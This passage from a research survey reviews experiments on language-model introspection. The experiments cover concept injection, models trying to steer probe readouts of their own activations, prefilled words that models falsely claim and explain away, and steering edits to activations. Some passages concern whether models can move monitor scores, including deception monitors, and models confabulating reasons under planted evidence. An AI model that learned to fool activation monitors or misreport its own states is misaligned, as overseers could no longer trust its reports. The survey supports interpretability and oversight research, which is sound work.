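Singh and colleagues raise a similar doubt about concept injection, in which researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices. Each trial usually either contains an injection or is ordinary, so a model could do well by detecting that something is odd, even if it could not tell that the oddity came from its activations.

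They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B rarely reported an injection on ordinary trials and detected a fair share of real injections. But they also often reported one when the prompt only described an obsession.

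Some of these errors may have occurred because no suitable answer was available, so Singh and colleagues added an option for a manipulated prompt. Llama still performed near chance and chose "injection" disproportionately often. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation.

The obsession prompt does change the model's activations, as any text does, so a report that something is unusual isn't entirely wrong. Singh and colleagues also expect that training could teach a model to separate the two cases. Without that training, these models would have trouble checking a readout in the prompt, because the readout itself changes the prompt and they can't reliably tell the effects of a strange message from a direct change to their activations.

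### Holding the sentence fixed

Aoki and colleagues removed the examples altogether. Their instructions tell the model to repeat one fixed sentence on every turn and to maximise a score, without explaining how the score works. After each of 50 turns, a probe reads the model's activations on the sentence and gives a probability p, for example that the sentence is positive. The model then sees one of three scores:

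- 100p, which rewards a shift toward positive;
- 100 − 100p, which rewards a shift toward negative;
- a random number from 0 to 100.

The random number is a placebo readout. The reversed score would be a false readout if it were described to the model as a measure of positivity, but without a description it is just a different target. If the model can control its activations, p should end up higher under the first score than under the second.

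The experiments covered four Llama and Qwen models, five layers of each, and probes for sentiment, morality and truth. After each turn, the researchers also asked the model to classify the sentence in a separate branch of the conversation. In the middle layer, the sentiment probe's output and the models' own ratings drifted toward positive under all three scores, including the random one. Without the reversed and random scores, the researchers could easily have mistaken this drift for control.

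Of 120 comparisons between the two opposite scores, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. All the effects were small, with Cohen's d or its equivalent for proportions below 0.5. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45 and Qwen3-32B for 6, so larger models were not consistently better.

Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models lack reliable control, although 45 results remained significant after correction for the number of tests, too many to dismiss as chance. Some of these could be reactions to good or bad scores. As the activations drift toward positive, the score rises for a model rewarded for positivity and falls for one rewarded for negativity. Good scores might then make a model's representation of the conversation more positive and bad scores make it more negative, which would look like control on a sentiment probe. Consistent with this, the sentiment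 data produced 24 of the 45 significant results, compared with 8 for the truth data.

The probes were right only 73% of the time on average, so the scores the models were trying to change were noisy. The models also had to produce the fixed sentence themselves and did so 94% of the time, so the visible text may have varied in the other 6%.

### Letting another model write the sentences

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* tests both explanations. In its first experiment, a writer model tries to raise or lower a score by composing a new sentence on each of 20 turns. The score comes from the activations of a subject model as it reads the sentence. The subject is sometimes the writer itself and sometimes a different model. If privileged access helps, a model should move its own score further than another equally skilled model can.

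The researchers tested five models with 20 to 32 billion parameters in each role, in every combination. They used 42 scores, most chosen to be hard to guess from the text. Some measured activations along directions that explain little variance, and others measured how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next. The researchers rescaled each score so that its median was 50 and the middle 98% of values spanned 100 points. They matched every session with one that used random scores, and measured the effect as the difference between the two.

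By turn 20, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by an average of 24 points in the intended direction, and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. The average shifts for the other three models were within a point of zero. Random scores served as the placebo, so the two large shifts are effects of the scores' content rather than of simply seeing a score.

To find out whether privileged access contributed, the researchers estimated each model's skill as a writer and its sensitivity as a subject, using only pairs of different models:

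expected effect = average effect + writer's skill + subject's sensitivity

As an invented example, if the average effect is 6 points, and a model's skill adds 8 and its sensitivity adds 2, the expected effect on its own score is 16 points. An actual effect of 25 points would leave 9 for privileged access to explain. In the experiment, no model did significantly better on itself than expected. Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts.

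Trial and error with the text can therefore explain most of these results. A score can steer what a model writes because the model learns which sentences raise it, as it could with a score from any outside source.

The comparison can't detect one form of control, though. A subject might change how it processes a sentence regardless of who wrote it, and this would count as sensitivity. The second experiment therefore fixes the sentence for 30 turns. The program inserts it each time, so the model writes nothing, and the conversation differs only in the instructions and the scores. The measure is:

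control = (real − random, when told to raise the score) − (real − random, when told to lower it)

The subtraction cancels drift from repetition and any reaction to real scores that is the same under both instructions. Three of the ten models tested showed some control. Qwen3.5-27B showed the most, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1 points and Gemma-4-31B at 0.4. The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero. In the two Qwen models, most of the effect appeared about two-thirds of the way through the layers, with very little at one-third.

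These effects are tiny. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, one standard deviation is about 21 points, so even the largest effect is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The effects are less likely than the results of Aoki and colleagues to be a reaction to good or bad news, because few of the 42 scores are related to sentiment, and a general reaction to success should raise some scores and lower others.

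Random scores are an imperfect control, however, because they jump around from turn to turn, while real scores for a fixed sentence tend to stay similar. A model told to raise its score might react to those jumps differently from one told to lower it, and the subtraction wouldn't remove that difference. The researchers considered showing scores from another sentence, which would have been a closer match, but thought the choice of sentence would be arbitrary. They also considered shuffling each session's real scores, but decided against it because of the computation required.

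### Telling the model what the score means

In half of the conditions in the cross-model study, the instructions said that the score came from the model's internal activations and described what it measured. In the other half, they mentioned only a hidden criterion. Both versions warned that the same sentence could receive different scores on different turns, which made the random scores more believable.

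With the sentence fixed, disclosing where the numbers came from made no difference to the two Qwen models, which responded to the relation between the numbers and their goal. For Gemma-4-31B, the effect at the final turn appeared only with disclosure, but it was so small that this difference deserves little weight.

A possible reason is that most of the descriptions were hard to act on. If the score measured sentiment, a model could try to think positively, but it is unclear what it could do about "a fixed direction lying among principal components 200 to 1000". More concrete descriptions did not help much. When the scores came from monitors for deception and similar properties, no model learned to lower them as instructed, even when told the property and given a suggested strategy.

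The difference in activations between real and random scores is a content effect, and the Qwen models showed it with or without the description. The format effect is harder to estimate because neither study of fixed sentences reports sessions in which the model repeats the sentence without seeing any scores. The drift that Aoki and colleagues saw under random scores could therefore come from the scores or from repeating a sentence 50 times.

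The sessions that combined disclosure with random scores come closest to a placebo readout in live feedback. The instructions said that the scores measured the model's activations, but they didn't. Comparing these sessions with those that showed random scores without disclosure would show whether a score changes a model's activations more when the model believes the score measures them.

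## Experiments that give a model misleading evidence about its own states

Neurofeedback experiments gave little evidence that models can access their own states well enough to catch a false readout, though many of the scores used measured properties that are hard to put into words. Concept injection tests this access more directly, because researchers choose the concept they plant and so know what a correct report would be. A model might be able to dispute a false readout if it can recognise a planted concept as foreign, but it could be misled if it takes the concept for its own.

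### How concept injection works

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.1. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", he gave the model the request "Tell me about dust", recorded its activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words:

v(dust) = activation for "dust" − average activation for other words

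He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In injection trials, a program multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. In control trials, the program added nothing.

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed that a concept had been injected, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because a model that had already written about dust for no reason, for example, could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

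Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. It never claimed an injection in 100 control trials, and neither did the other models that Anthropic had released. Weak injections often went unnoticed, while very strong ones caused garbled text or left the model unable to talk about anything but the injected concept. Sometimes the model denied detecting an injection but mentioned the concept anyway, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

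An injected concept might also make the model more likely to talk about that concept, and claiming to detect an injection is an easy way to bring it up. To test this, Lindsey used a prompt that invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention the injected concept without claiming to detect an injection, but it still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials.

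A model using this ability to check readouts would miss most planted states. There were no false alarms in 100 trials, but the true rate could still be up to about 3%. If one state in 100 were planted, 1,000 checks would catch about 2 of the 10 planted states and could raise up to 30 false alarms. Lindsey had also told the model to expect injections. When he only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept.

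### Putting a word in the model's mouth

Lindsey's next experiment tests whether planted evidence can change a model's account of something it appears to have done. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, then wrote the model's reply himself, using a random word such as "bread". (Writing part of a model's reply for it is called prefilling.) When he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident, models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

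He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words while changing the model's activations in one of several ways:

- he injected nothing;
- he injected the prefilled word ("bread") while the model read the sentence, before the reply;
- he injected a random other word at the same place;
- he injected the prefilled word only afterwards, while the model read the question about whether it had meant it.

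Injecting "bread" before the reply made Opus 4.1 less likely to call the word an accident. The model often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting a random other word did not have this effect, nor did injecting "bread" after the reply. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, though many of the other models showed it to some degree.

The visible conversation had the same form in every condition, and the model never chose the word. Only the activations differed, so they must have caused the false claim of ownership. The random-word control rules out the possibility that any disturbance makes the model more agreeable. The late injection rules out the possibility that "bread" only has to be active when the model answers. Injecting the right concept in the right place misled the model because it made it look as though the model had been thinking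 of bread before it "spoke".

It is less clear how the model used this evidence. It may have consulted a stored trace of what it had planned to say, or it may have inferred what it would have said from a representation of the sentence that now included the injected concept of bread. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so the injection had not simply overwritten the text. But the injection could still have made the sentence seem to be about bread, and the models that Singh and colleagues tested could not reliably tell internal interventions from altered inputs. The model's reports depend on false internal evidence under either explanation, but only the first involves a memory of an intention.

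The scoring also makes the effect look somewhat larger, because a reply counted as acceptance even if the model claimed the word and then backed away from its own strange explanation.

The experiment measured whether the model accepted as its own a word that was not a right or wrong answer to anything. The effect could plausibly interfere with correction, since a model that mistakes a slip for a deliberate choice has less reason to revise it. Nobody has tested this with a wrong answer to a maths problem in place of "bread". The experiment also does not show what a written readout would do, since a model told in writing that it had been planning to say "bread" could doubt it.

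### Noticing an injection without knowing what it was

Lindsey's criteria combine noticing an injection with naming it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) measured these separately in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen claimed an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%, and neither did so in the control trials. Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of replies and Llama in at most 12.9%.

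The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The others tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the content, an injection of "trumpets" should at least have led to guesses about music.

The right answers may not have come from introspection either. The program kept adding the concept while the model wrote its reply, which makes any model more likely to mention that concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen claimed injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in the middle and later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones. At one layer, they appeared after about 43 words on average, compared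 with about 12. The injection may have taken time to push the model away from "apple".

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened without identifying what. This resembles a format effect. Such a model would report an injection whether the injected concept was "spider" or "harbour", and it might name "apple" in both cases. It would therefore have little basis for judging whether a readout of "spider" was correct.

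One of their tests comes close to combining an injection with a true readout. The researchers normally write "Ok." as the model's reply to the instructions, but here they wrote the injected concept, such as "Bread.", so the right word was already in the conversation. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and 9.3 in Llama, and detection by up to 11.4 points in Qwen and 7.8 in Llama. When nothing was injected, the word never led either model to claim an injection. The models may have named the concept more often only because they copied the word. Writing "Bread." before an injection of "dust" would show whether a false word misleads the model as easily as a true one helps it.

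### When a yes is not a detection

An injection can also make a model say yes for reasons unrelated to introspection. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B while it read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought. They measured the margin between YES and NO just before the model answered. Without an injection, the margin was −3.96, clearly favoring NO, so they scored detection by how far an injection moved the margin from that baseline. By this measure, detection accuracy was 97.3% for strong injections at the first layer.

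They then repeated the same injections with questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The margin moved toward YES by 3.22 on these questions, compared with 3.19 on the question about injections. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The injection had pushed the model toward YES whatever the question, and this yes-bias accounted for all of the apparent detection. (The average shift wasn't even large enough to make the model actually answer YES.)

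A general bias toward answering yes explains Lindsey's results less well. Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often when he injected concepts while asking it unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. But a bias can also be specific to questions that resemble the one about injections. Lederman and Mahowald found that, for many injection layers, Qwen3-235B claimed that another model had received an injection as often as it claimed that it had. Even at a setting where it reported injections in itself more often than in another model, it said it felt as though it had hands 29% of the time, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Detection rates were higher than these, so bias doesn't explain the whole effect, but it may account for a good part of a raw detection rate.

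Hahami and colleagues then dropped the yes-or-no question. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. A general bias toward answering YES can't help with this task, and the model still chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. Both results depended on injecting in the first few layers, and accuracy fell to chance when the injection was in later ones. So even a small model can use information about a change to its activations, although asking it directly whether a change occurred is a poor way to test for this.

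### Reporting a change and locating it

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce such reports. They gave the model a prompt listing ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of the words or nowhere. The model had to answer with the label of that word, or "none" if there was no injection. Only the first token of the answer counted, so the model could not draw on anything it had already written.

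The components Zou and colleagues found are attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, affects whether the model reports any change. One or two router heads in a later layer affect which word it reports.

To separate the two roles, they ran the model with an injection at one word, say the third, and saved the gate heads' outputs. They ran it again with an injection at another word, say the eighth, and saved the router heads' outputs. They then inserted both sets of outputs into a run without an injection. The table gives percentages averaged over six ways of labelling the words.

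| Model | Correct label after an ordinary injection | "None" when there was no injection | Mixed run: label from the gate heads | Mixed run: label from the router heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5 | 89.4 | 2.9 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 62.8 | 3.2 | 37.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.9 | 87.8 | 4.9 | 40.1 |

When the models named a word in the mixed runs, they mostly named the one indicated by the router heads. When Zou and colleagues reset the gate heads to their normal outputs in a run with an injection, the models answered "none" more often, even though the router heads still carried the injection's location. A model can therefore report no change even when it internally encodes where the change is.

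The accuracy figures are somewhat inflated because Zou and colleagues tested only concepts that had done well in an earlier round. When they tried random directions of the same size, the models located the change less often than chance, which suggests that the size of the disturbance was not enough by itself for the models to locate it. However, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cautions that disturbances of the same size can damage the model's processing by different amounts, so a random direction is an imperfect control.

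Finding a mistake takes more than finding the word that carries an injection. The model is told to look for a change, and the task doesn't depend on what the concept means. A model might locate an injected "ant" without realising that the concept had led it to count six legs.

### A document about introspection

If models hold more information than they report, the right prompt might bring it out. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept while the model processed a prewritten opening exchange, then removed the injection before asking about it. The model could therefore detect the injection only through traces in the stored results of its earlier processing.

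When asked directly, the model almost always denied that there had been an injection. It gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt. It argued that models can introspect, explained how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones, and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, these probabilities rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

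To test whether the document's content mattered, they replaced it with four others of similar length: meaningless filler, a poetic text about attention, a cheerful text about gardening, and a history of introspection in human psychology. Accuracy, averaged over cases with and without an injection, was about 50% (chance) with no document, at most 57% with any of the four controls, and 70% with the document about AI introspection. If we treat the controls as placebos, adding a document accounts for at most 7 points of the gain, and its content for at least 13.

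However, the document's content may have helped without giving the model useful instructions. In another version, where the prompt falsely said that the researchers had retrained the model's weights, the document also raised accuracy, to 84%, even though its explanation was about activations. When the prompt asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, the model scored 68% without any document, and the meaningless filler helped most, raising accuracy to 84%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

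One possible explanation is that training teaches models to deny having internal states, and the document weakens that habit in Qwen. A logit lens supports part of this, showing a strong "yes" signal a few layers before the end of the model that the last two or three layers weakened. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also cite work on Gemma-3-27B in which removing directions linked to refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. If this explanation is right, a document could change what a model reports without changing what it can detect.

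The model also kept some information about which concept it had received. When choosing from a shuffled list of nine concepts, it identified "programming" almost every time under the best prompt, but never "cats" or "bread". This seems to conflict with the view that detection ignores content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that such choices show that the injection's effects persist, but not that the model recognises them as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

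The finding suggests that in live feedback, the text around a readout can strongly affect how a model responds to it. For example, adding an explanation of what a probe is might change the response to the same score. But the direction of the effect could depend on the model, as it did with Llama, and these experiments measured only answers about injections.

### Examples from the wrong source

A prompt can also contain misleading evidence about how a model behaves in a given state. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), a workshop paper, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers steered each model toward joy, anger, fear or calm and saved its answers to questions about its state. They then asked the same model, without steering, to predict how it would answer if steered toward one of these states, such as joy. Some prompts included four example answers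 the model had given while steered toward a different state, such as anger.

They scored how many meaningful words each prediction shared with the two sets of answers:

source pull = overlap with the anger answers − overlap with the joy answers

A positive number means the prediction was closer to the wrong set. In a separate format, the model was given true or false labels for where the examples came from.

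| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Examples from the wrong source | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| Separate format, no label | +0.012 | +0.053 | +0.067 |
| Separate format, correct label | −0.002 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| Separate format, false label | −0.010 | +0.094 | +0.041 |

The wrong examples shifted all three models' predictions toward the wrong answers, and correct labels reduced this shift to about zero. The effect of false labels was less consistent. The shifts were small. A model that reproduced its joy answers exactly would score between about −0.75 and −0.96, and even Llama's shift of 0.126 covers only about 14% of the distance to that score. Predictions made without examples were barely closer to the right answers than to the wrong ones, which suggests that the models had little information about how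 steering would affect them.

The model was not steered when it made its prediction, so it had no joyful state to examine, and following the examples was reasonable. The experiment therefore doesn't show that false text can override accurate introspection. It does suggest that experiments using placebo and false readouts taken from other cases should control how the prompt describes their source. A model may discount a readout that is correctly labeled as coming from another question, and the experiment would then underestimate the harm the same readout does when it looks genuine.

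### Effects on answers to ordinary questions

The best evidence on task answers comes from questions that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included only as controls and asked after the same injections. On factual questions with obvious answers, such as whether water contains hydrogen and oxygen, the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. On matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, it moved by up to 8 points. On questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it moved by up to 25.8 points. Under several prompts, the answers to these last questions moved more than the answers about injections did.

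That last group had only four questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the pattern fits the worry that false readouts do the most damage where a model is least sure of its answer. The injected concepts, which included love, bread and music, had nothing to do with the questions, so they were more like placebos than false readouts, yet they could still shift an uncertain answer.

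## Experiments that write a readout's content into the activations

The concepts that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues wrote into a model's activations were unrelated to their questions. In other experiments, researchers chose the content to produce a particular answer, or to make the model more accurate, confident or honest.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". NLA descriptions of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had chosen the rhyme before it began the second line.

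To test this, the researchers rewrote a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the old and new versions into vectors, and the difference between them, Δ, became the edit. They added it at the line break only, in the layer the NLA reads:

h' = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The subtraction cancels whatever the two reconstructions share, including any error the reconstructor makes in both. The scaling means that α alone sets the size of the edit. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation, however little the two descriptions differ. The shift that Denamganaï measured for a one-token change is only about 3% of the vector's length, so this formula would enlarge it about 18 times. (The couplet edit changed many more words, so it probably needed less enlargement.)

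At α = 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", in about equal numbers, and the researchers put the overall success rate at roughly 50%. Some lines were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Neither new word rhymes with "grab it", so the edit seems to have made its own words more likely more than it gave the model a new plan for the rhyme.

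The researchers also tried replacing the activation with one reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect in Opus 4.6 but consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA trained on the layer where earlier work had located the planning. In Opus 4.6, the plan may matter more at another layer, or it may be spread over several tokens.

### Does a successful edit confirm the description?

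Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that even if changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changes the ending, this does not show that the original description correctly explained what the activation at the line break was doing. Their reason is that subtracting one reconstruction from the other leaves a vector for whatever the researchers changed in the wording, and adding that vector may affect the model in much the same way as putting the new wording in a prompt. On this view, the experiment shows only that the activation can affect the ending.

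Their objection depends on the difference between identifying a state and explaining it. A description that mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" may identify the right vector even if it is wrong about what the model uses those words for.

Researchers could test the objection by editing a false description. Suppose the description had mentioned a horse when the model had never planned to write "horse", and the researchers had changed "horse" to "mouse". The difference vector would still point toward "mouse" and might still change the ending. If edits to false descriptions worked as well as edits to true ones, successful steering would not be evidence that a description was true.

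Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answer the objection with a second experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA descriptions at the end of the formula and steered with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector of the same kind, and all of its answers were still numbers. The edit never mentioned a particular answer, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word. They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief the model held before it chose a number.

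Šekrst and Geld reply that the state might equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward some output, since steering would affect all of these the same way. The random vector controls for the disturbance but not for the idea of a penalty. A closer placebo would be a "penalty" vector made from descriptions of an unrelated text. The behaviour was also fragile, changing with the size of the reward and small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

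Other ways of making steering vectors raise a similar doubt. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested four of them on 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. If a vector for a concept encodes that concept, its breakdown into sparse autoencoder (SAE) features should include the matching feature. That feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, not significantly more often than chance. The SAE could be at fault rather than the vectors. But if two methods give different directions for the same concept, steering successfully with one method's direction doesn't confirm a readout from the other method.

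The objection matters for anyone who uses steering to check whether a readout is true before relying on it. Someone who just wants to change the output can ignore much of it, because they only need the edit to work.

### Swapping one lens word for another

The J-lens swaps in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* depend more directly on what the model was already representing. If the activation contains an amount a of the "spider" direction and an amount b of the "ant" direction, the swap gives:

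h' = h + (b − a)·v(spider) + (a − b)·v(ant)

With a = 5 and b = 1, the swap removes 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 units of "ant". With a = 1.2 and b = 1, it changes each by only 0.2 units. A swap can therefore raise the new concept only to the old one's strength, whereas the experimenter chooses the size of an NLA edit.

Gurnee and colleagues tested swaps on three kinds of task. In the first, the model thought of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. In the second, it answered questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the one about the animal that spins webs. In the third, the prompt named an item, such as France, and the model had to give its capital, language or continent.

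| Task | Example of a swap | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item | Soccer to rugby | Sonnet 4.5 | New item in the top five answers in 88% of trials |
| Use an unstated step | Spider to ant, so 8 becomes 6 | Haiku 4.5 | New answer ranked first in 54% |
| Use an unstated step | Same | Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Use an unstated step | Same | Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| Use a named item | France to China | Sonnet 4.5 | 76 of 192 trials (40%) |
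| Use a named item, double strength | Same | Sonnet 4.5 | 101 of 192 trials (53%) |

In the trials with named items, swaps failed mainly when the original concept was only weakly present, as one would expect from the formula. They worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. The model may compute with small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

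A swap could also work by accident if the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "eight". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate concepts or the answers at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the animal before computing the number of legs.

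An experiment with a couplet gave a cleaner result than the one with the mouse. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to end on "fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model appears to have written toward the new ending, though this is only one example.

Swaps don't affect some tasks even when the readout is accurate. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared on the J-lens list whatever the task was. After a swap to "French", the model identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence placed in the middle. So correcting the word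 on the list would not correct the model's output on every task that depends on the language.

The swaps on factual questions all replaced a correct concept with an incorrect one. Their success rates measure how often false content leads to a specific wrong answer, not how often a swap can repair a mistake. To repair a mistake, a program would have to identify both the wrong concept, "ant", and the correct replacement, "spider".

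### Subtracting an error signal

A probe that predicts errors gives only a direction that tends to go with wrong answers, not a replacement like "spider". *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tests whether acting on this direction corrects the answers.

The probe reads the activation at the end of a written solution to a maths problem. On new problems, its AUROC was 0.96 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B. The text showed little sign of the errors, and stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

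While the models wrote new solutions, the researchers subtracted the error direction:

h' = h − α·(h·w)·w

Here w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Setting α to 1 removes the error component, and larger values reverse it, so α = 8 leaves −7 times the original component. The largest accuracy gain was from 60% to 64%, for the 7B model at α = 8. The same α lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 53% to 47%.

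In another test, which the researchers consider their strongest, they took problems that a model solved only some of the time and blended activations from a correct solution into a new attempt. An equal blend lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero. The researchers conclude that the error signal is diagnostic and not causal.

I don't think this follows from the blending test, which altered the whole activation and not just the error signal.

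It also did more damage than a complete replacement, which left accuracy at 35%. An average of two activations from different solutions may fit neither solution, whatever happens to the error signal.

On the same kind of problem, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which doesn't fit the conclusion. But this model's scores in the test all match multiples of 1/15, so the test probably had 15 problems and the gain was from 5 right answers to 7. That sample is too small to show whether the subtraction had an effect.

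Two further tests used the probe from outside the model. When a program picked the attempt with the lowest error score out of 12, the 3B model reached 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote. At least one attempt was right for 88% of problems. Having the models revise every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points. Even using the answer key to choose which answers to revise raised accuracy by only 1 point. The 3B model got 40% of problems wrong, so revision fixed about one in 40 of its wrong answers.

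The probe's high AUROC may partly explain the disappointment, because it compares solutions to different problems. When the 3B model gave both correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, their average error scores were 0.28 and 0.48, a moderate difference (Cohen's d of 0.55). Much of the signal could therefore reflect problem difficulty, and removing a representation of difficulty wouldn't make a problem easier.

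### Raising and lowering confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option, which was to abstain. To find a confidence direction, they took questions the model had answered correctly and calculated a margin for each:

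margin = probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining

The researchers took the model's average activation for 25 questions with large margins and subtracted its average for 25 questions with small margins. They then added or subtracted the resulting vector while the model answered 500 other questions.

| | Strongest push toward low confidence | Strongest push toward high confidence |
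|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy on the questions it answered | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 19.8% | 49.9% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 13.7% | 43.1% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. Pushing toward high confidence made the model answer many more questions, and about half of the extra answers were right. The intervention strongly affected whether the model answered but only slightly the accuracy of its answers.

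It is less certain that the vector represents confidence. Because the margin includes the probability of abstaining, the vector may partly encode a preference for or against doing so. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift also includes the probability of abstaining, so the analysis partly explains the choice to abstain by the probability of making that choice.

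Even if the vector does represent confidence, the two studies don't conflict, because they measure different outcomes. A signal can make a model withhold an answer without containing anything that would help it find a better one. The maths study showed that its error signal did little to help repair solutions. It did not test whether the signal affected other behaviour, such as abstaining, so calling the signal "not causal" is too broad. To compare the two directly, researchers could let the maths models abstain and measure whether adding or subtracting the error direction changes how often they do.

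Neither steering method gives the model information about which answers are wrong. Kumaran and colleagues applied the same vector to every question, so making the model abstain only when it is likely to be wrong would require varying the vector's strength according to a separate readout.

### An apparent improvement in calibration

A change in how often a model answers can also hide a loss of accuracy. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for SAE features in Qwen3.6-27B that distinguish entities the model knows from ones it doesn't. The best single feature had an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for an ordinary probe. A model that used this information well would answer questions about known entities and decline questions about unknown ones.

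Steering with the single feature had no effect on refusals. Switching off the top 200 features together did, and the effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of switching off 200 random features. Vicentino then had another model check the answers, and the apparent improvement in calibration turned out to be the model answering more often with made-up facts. For known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and correct answers fell from 8% to zero. The remaining responses, which presumably include the refusals, fell from 30% to 23%.

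The random features served as a control and showed that it mattered which features Vicentino switched off, but not whether the effect was good or bad. The baseline figures are also strange, since a model that answers correctly only 8% of the time doesn't seem to know much about the "known" entities.

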